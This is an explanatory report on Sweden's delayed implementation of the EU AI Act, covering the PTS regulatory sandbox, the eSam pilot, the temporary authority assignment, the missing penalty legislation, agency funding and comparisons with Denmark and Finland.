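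If a company sold a non-compliant recruitment system in January 2028 and PTS discovered the fault in March 2030, PTS could still order the company to correct the system but could no longer fine it for that sale. With a five-year limit, PTS would have until January 2033 to impose a fine. A short limit gives companies certainty sooner, but it benefits those whose breaches are hardest to detect. The case for five years is therefore stronger, and the inquiry's parallel with cybersecurity does little to weaken it.

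A related proposal, according to Region Dalarna, would require a provider that closes down to report who is responsible for keeping its documentation. Investigators could then still find out how a system worked if a problem was discovered after the company had closed.

PTS also found a gap in the rules on fees. EU law lets member states allow their authorities to recover the cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules. The inquiry thought existing Swedish legislation was enough for this. PTS disagrees, because the draft ordinance does not specifically authorise the market surveillance authorities to issue rules on such fees. The draft gives PTS a general power to issue implementing rules, but PTS does not consider that this power covers fees.

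PTS also finds it unclear whether Sweden can apply some of the AI Act's labelling requirements to media that the constitution protects. Articles 16, 23 and 48 require certain information on a product or its packaging, such as the provider's name and the CE mark. However, two constitutional laws, the Freedom of the Press Act and the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, restrict how ordinary legislation may regulate the media. PTS cites a government bill that proposed constitutional changes to allow certain accessibility requirements, which suggests that the AI Act could need a similar solution.

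### How the sandbox would work

The inquiry proposed a single sandbox for all sectors, run by PTS. Sweden could add others later, with PTS coordinating them. PTS would bring in other authorities for each project. For an AI system that helps hospitals prioritise patients, it might involve Läkemedelsverket on medical safety and IMY on personal data. According to Region Dalarna, PTS and the participating authorities would make decisions jointly.

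The provider and the authority first agree on a plan with goals, conditions, methods and a timetable. The provider develops and tests the system under guidance. At the end it receives a report that notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take into account in its favour. Providers that follow the plan and the guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

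PTS could charge for participation in the sandbox, although the AI Act makes access free for small and medium-sized companies apart from exceptional costs. New secrecy rules would protect what participants reveal to the authorities, and private participants would have a duty of confidentiality. Region Dalarna considers this a condition for taking part, since a health care project could expose information about patients.

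AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, with more than 170 partners, welcomes the sandbox in its *Remissvar för SOU 2025:101 Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026). It warns that organisations may stay away if responsibilities and legal consequences are unclear. It also wants the authorities to turn lessons from individual projects into general guidance. Secrecy makes this harder, because the most useful lessons may depend on details that a company wants to protect. AI Sweden therefore asks for coordinated guidance on what authorities may share.

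### What the eSam pilot found

Swedish agencies have already piloted a version of the sandbox. eSam, a voluntary cooperation programme for public agencies, ran the pilot with IMY and published the final report, *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda*, in 2026. The Companies Registration Office and the Tax Agency took part throughout, and PTS joined for the last of four cases.

- Arbetsförmedlingen's system would suggest new occupations that match a jobseeker's existing skills.
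- A system for the Government Offices would find relevant passages in consultation replies and summarise them.
- The Tax Agency's system would support criminal investigations by, for example, comparing interviews and analysing evidence.
- Another Tax Agency system would assess the ability to pay, to help the agency manage its risks as a creditor.

For each case, a group of lawyers, AI developers, security specialists and managers held six to ten half-day meetings. They worked from an oral description and a sketch of the planned system. They used a fixed set of questions to discuss whether the system was an AI system, what its boundaries were, how risky it was and which roles the organisations involved had under the Act. In the report on the last case, eSam (2025) concluded that the tool for assessing ability to pay was an AI system but probably not high-risk.

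The participants found the Act manageable, and much of the work consisted of documentation and routines. They had more trouble deciding where one AI system ends and another begins. Bought components were another problem. A transcription service may not be high-risk by itself, but an agency that builds it into a high-risk system must show that the whole system meets the requirements. The agency may be unable to do so if the supplier will not disclose how it trained the service.

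The pilot supports the use of small, mixed teams and concrete cases, but it was limited. All the participating organisations were public, the questions were hypothetical and the conclusions were not binding. The group left out data protection, cybersecurity and Swedish law, although questions about other rules kept arising. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how a start-up would fare or how long a full assessment would take.

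For the same reason, the new sandbox cannot replace the one IMY already runs. IMY's sandbox covers data protection, while the new one would cover the AI Act, although the pilot borrowed some of IMY's working methods. eSam expects authorities to coordinate separate sandboxes rather than merge them. A company developing a recruitment tool could then get help with both data protection law and the AI Act, but many of its other legal questions would remain.

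Besides discussion, participants also suggested offering computing power and technical checks, such as examining whether a dataset contains personal data. The AI Act does not oblige PTS to provide these, and eSam recommends flexible support that draws on existing facilities. It warns that long queues could make the sandbox an obstacle to innovation. Companies may also expect proof that their whole system is legal when the project has examined only part of it.

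### Testing outside the sandbox

A provider can also test certain high-risk systems on real users without joining the sandbox, but it needs approval from a market surveillance authority. The inquiry proposed that PTS, IMY and Finansinspektionen approve and supervise these tests, and that they be allowed to charge fees. Under the AI Act, a test may normally last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

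AI Sweden wants clear limits for such tests. Region Dalarna supports the division between the three authorities, but its own example shows how difficult it can be to apply. The region suggests that PTS or IMY might be responsible for a trial of an AI system in a hospital. It then notes that many health care AI systems instead fall under Läkemedelsverket's rules for medical devices, and assumes that a general system would go to PTS.

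## How ready Sweden is: the temporary assignment, funding and legislation

Sweden has named authorities for the AI Act but has not adopted the law that would give them full powers. A search in early December 2026 found no referral of the supplementary act to the Council on Legislation, no bill in parliament and no decision to extend the temporary assignment beyond 31 December.

### Sweden's record against the deadlines

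| Duty under the AI Act | EU deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Five named on 4 June 2026, until 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt rules on penalties | 2 August 2025 | No bill found |
| Have a regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2027 | PTS has the task of setting one up |

The government named the authorities ten months late. The AI Act's first bans had applied since February 2025, so for sixteen months no Swedish authority was responsible for checking compliance with them. The government published its decision on 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the transparency duties took effect.

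Sweden could hardly have met the deadline through the ordinary legislative process. The government set up the inquiry in September 2024, ten and a half months before the deadline. The inquiry worked for almost ten months, and a Swedish law also needs a consultation, a review by the Council on Legislation and a vote in parliament.

Naming authorities temporarily was much quicker, because the government can do that without parliament. The inquiry saw reasons to name market surveillance authorities while the ministry prepared the legislation, and PTS agreed in February 2026. The government acted on the idea eight months after the inquiry's report. It could have named authorities before August 2025, but it would have had to choose them without the inquiry's advice.

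### What a government assignment can do

Swedish agencies are separate from the ministries, and the government steers them through ordinances, yearly budget instructions and individual assignments. An assignment (*regeringsuppdrag*) is a decision that orders an agency to carry out a task. It binds the agency but cannot place new burdens on companies or private individuals, because such burdens generally require an act of parliament.

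The June decision gives the five authorities formal status under Article 70. They can publish guidance, answer questions, receive complaints and work with their counterparts in other member states. Swedac and Läkemedelsverket can designate and notify certification bodies. PTS can start building the sandbox, though its assignment to do so ends seven months before the EU requires the sandbox to be running.

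The authorities can also rely on parts of the AI Act that apply directly. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities access to documentation and data, although this will matter little until the high-risk requirements apply. Other powers depend on national law. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation requires member states to give their authorities powers such as unannounced inspections, and the supplementary act is meant to do this for AI systems. Until it exists, a company that refuses to cooperate may be able to dispute the authority's powers.

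The assignment also cannot solve the secrecy problem that PTS described, because adding an exception or a rule that transfers secrecy between authorities would require changing the secrecy legislation.

If the assignment lapses, companies must still follow the AI Act, but Sweden will again have no authorities named under it. Authorities in other member states would have no official Swedish contact point to warn about a dangerous system. The government can prevent this with a single decision, and a natural time to make it would be December, when it normally issues the agencies' budget instructions for the coming year.

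### Can any Swedish authority impose fines?

No Swedish authority appears able to impose a fine under the AI Act today. The government's June decision gave the five authorities supervisory tasks but no power to fine. Article 99 of the Act does not give them that power either, since it requires each member state to lay down its own penalty rules and lets national law decide whether courts or authorities impose the fines. In Sweden those rules exist only in the inquiry's draft. The rules on conditional fines are also still in draft, so an authority that orders a company to stop using a banned system cannot yet threaten it with a fine under the AI Act if it does not comply.

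A Swedish authority needs the supplementary act before it can fine anyone for breaking the AI Act's transparency duties, but news coverage can give a different impression. When the duties took effect, Colliander (2026), in *AI-lagen träder i kraft*, told Swedish companies that they risked fines of up to €15 million, which is the ceiling in the AI Act.

The gap will probably leave some breaches permanently unpunished. Sweden's constitution forbids retroactive criminal penalties, and Swedish law extends the principle to administrative fines that work as punishment. For example, if an employer used AI to read its employees' emotions in 2025 and stopped in 2026, the authority could not normally fine it under a supplementary act that took effect in 2027. If the employer continued after the act took effect, the authority could fine it for the later period.

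Companies still run some risk in the meantime. IMY can impose GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover when a banned system also processes personal data unlawfully, as emotion recognition at work often would. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. A Swedish firm that sells its AI system in another member state is also subject to the authorities there.

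The new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, but Sweden cannot yet impose the fines that the AI Act provides for breaking them. IMY, the supervisor under the assignment, can still investigate the provider of an app that makes people in photographs appear naked. It may also be able to use the GDPR, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. The police can pursue some of the resulting images as crimes.

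### The missing bill

The inquiry proposed that the supplementary act take effect on 2 August 2026. Several authorities replied to the consultation only in the second half of February, which left the ministry about four months to revise the draft, consult the Council on Legislation and get a bill through parliament before the summer recess.

The ministry also had a reason to wait. According to Regeringen, the EU institutions negotiated the Omnibus during the spring and agreed on it at the beginning of May, so a bill written before then might have referred to dates and provisions that were about to change. This explains a delay for the high-risk rules better than a delay for the bans and transparency duties, most of which the Omnibus did not change. The ministry could have first proposed a short act with powers and penalties for those rules.

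Sweden then held an election on 13 September, and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson asked to resign four days later, according to *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), a notice from Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament. He stayed on as head of a caretaker government, which by convention avoids politically contested proposals. Parliament approved him for a new term on 30 November, with 127 votes in favour and 158 against. A Swedish prime minister is rejected only if a majority of all 349 members vote no. The new cabinet followed on 4 December, according to Regeringen's *Sveriges nya regering* (2026).

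The four governing parties hold 136 seats. Xinhua's *Sweden's 78-day deadlock ends with fragile coalition in divided parliament* (2026) reports that analysts warn divisions in parliament and within the coalition could stall important legislation and disrupt the budget. The supplementary act is less likely to stall than most bills, because EU law requires Sweden to have penalty rules and most consultation respondents accepted the act's main design. Fines against public authorities, which SKR opposes, are the most likely point of conflict.

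When the Swedish government sent its proposal on real-time face recognition to the Council on Legislation on 27 November 2025, it planned for the law to take effect about five months later, on 1 May 2026. At the same pace, a supplementary act referred in January 2027 could be in force by the summer, almost two years after the EU deadline for penalty rules but before the high-risk requirements apply.

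### PTS takes over Digg

According to its budget request, *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029*, PTS is due to take over the tasks of Digg, the digital government agency, by 1 January 2027, the day after the assignment ends.

The merger does not in itself threaten the lead role that the inquiry proposed for PTS, since PTS continues to exist and takes over Digg's tasks. In its *Remissvar på betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), Digg supports the new law, the division of responsibilities and the choice of PTS for the lead role.

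The combined agency should know more about how public bodies use AI. PTS is responsible for AI in education and public benefits, where the main users are municipalities and state agencies, which Digg has been helping to digitalise. A new guide for municipalities could draw on Digg's contacts and PTS's supervisory experience.

But the merger also brings promotion and supervision closer together. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen* (2026) orders Digg and PTS to support Sweden's national AI strategy and to report jointly by 28 February each year from 2027 to 2030. The two agencies will have merged by the first report. The merged agency may then encourage a municipality to adopt AI and later have to investigate how the municipality uses it. Many Swedish agencies combine guidance with supervision, and PTS can separate the staff who do each.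 Still, the unions that doubt whether PTS knows enough about fundamental rights and working life have another reason to want a clear division between the two roles.

Timing is the more immediate difficulty. PTS will be merging two organisations while it should be recruiting AI specialists, preparing a sandbox for August 2027 and getting ready to coordinate ten other authorities. If the government extends the assignment only briefly, PTS will also have to plan without knowing how long its mandate will last.

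### Money asked for and money given

In its consultation reply, IMY asks for a permanent funding increase of SEK 10 million in 2027 and a further SEK 10 million in 2028. Of the 2027 increase, SEK 3 million relates to the separate law on real-time face recognition, so in its *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029 för Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* IMY asks for SEK 7 million for the AI Act in 2027, another SEK 10 million in 2028 and no further increase in 2029.

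Both increases are permanent and add up, so IMY would have SEK 7 million more for the AI Act in 2027 and SEK 17 million more in each of 2028 and 2029, a total of SEK 41 million. If an employee costs about SEK 1 million a year including overheads, the full annual increase would pay for about 17 people. IMY wants the money mainly to guide law enforcement authorities, so that uncertainty about the rules does not stop them from innovating.

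In the spring amending budget it submitted to Riksdagen in April 2026, the government proposed only SEK 1 million for IMY. An amending budget changes spending in the current year, so this money was for 2026, the year IMY began its new role, and did not answer the request for 2027. The June decision mentions no funding for any of the five authorities.

PTS gave no sum in its consultation reply, but said that its work would depend on its funding, its mandate and the time it had to prepare. The agency also corrected the inquiry's statement that it charges no fees for market surveillance of radio equipment. It explained that telecom operators and holders of radio licences pay a fee that finances this work, and that a company whose equipment fails a test must also pay for the test.

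AI supervision has no such obvious group of payers. PTS may supervise schools, recruitment firms and software developers that have never registered with it. Unless the government grants PTS's request for the power to set fees, most of the money for AI supervision will have to come from the state budget.

The 2027 budget is unlikely to provide new money. The caretaker government submitted it on 12 November (Regeringen, 2026), and the rules for such a budget mean that it largely follows the previous year's (Säfvelin, 2026). Spending on defence and prisons continues to grow, while several other sectors and agencies get less.

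The new government can still change the figures. Cavling (2026) reports in *Nya näringsministern* that work on an amending budget was due to begin the weekend after the cabinet took office. The new industry minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, calls AI the government's most important issue alongside the climate, but her interest is in growth, so supervision will have to compete with growth measures for money.

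Other new duties may also take up IMY's staff time. IMY expects tasks under EU rules on health data and on the exchange of data between public authorities, and possibly under a proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material. It cannot yet estimate the number of cases, and it warns that a large compulsory caseload could displace other work. A separate EU proposal could move some supervision of electronic privacy from PTS to IMY.

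### Does the postponement leave enough time?

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for Annex I products. An authority that hired a full team of inspectors now would have few high-risk cases for them. The government can also write a better law now that the Omnibus is final. The authorities omitted from the temporary assignment were all meant to supervise Annex I products, so they have more than a year and a half before those requirements begin.

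IMY says it needs the funding increases for 2027 and 2028 even if the EU postpones parts of the Act, because guidance has to come before the requirements apply. A police authority that starts buying an AI system in early 2027 needs to know what the Act will require when the system is ready, as does a municipality that signs a multi-year contract.

Agencies also need time to build experience, but without an assignment, those such as Konsumentverket, which is new to AI products, have no formal role under the Act that would justify spending money on preparations. The postponement helps them only if the government soon decides which agency will do what.

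The postponement does not help with the bans and the transparency duties, because they already apply. Each month without a supplementary act adds more breaches that Swedish authorities will never be able to fine.

### Other member states

Other countries are also late, but two of Sweden's Nordic neighbours were faster. Denmark's government presented its counterpart to the supplementary act, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), on 26 February 2025, more than seven months before the Swedish inquiry reported. The Danish parliament adopted the law in May, and it took effect on 2 August 2025, the EU deadline. Danish authorities have since completed their first checks on prohibited practices.

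Finland's law on AI supervision took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the Swedish inquiry, Finland chose to divide supervision among many existing authorities, and it made its communications agency, Traficom, the single point of contact. Dividing supervision among authorities therefore does not explain why Sweden is behind.

Denmark and Finland legislated early, so they must now check their laws against the Omnibus, while Sweden can take the amendments into account from the start. But amending an act is less work than writing one, and in the meantime the Danish and Finnish authorities can gain experience with the rules that already apply.
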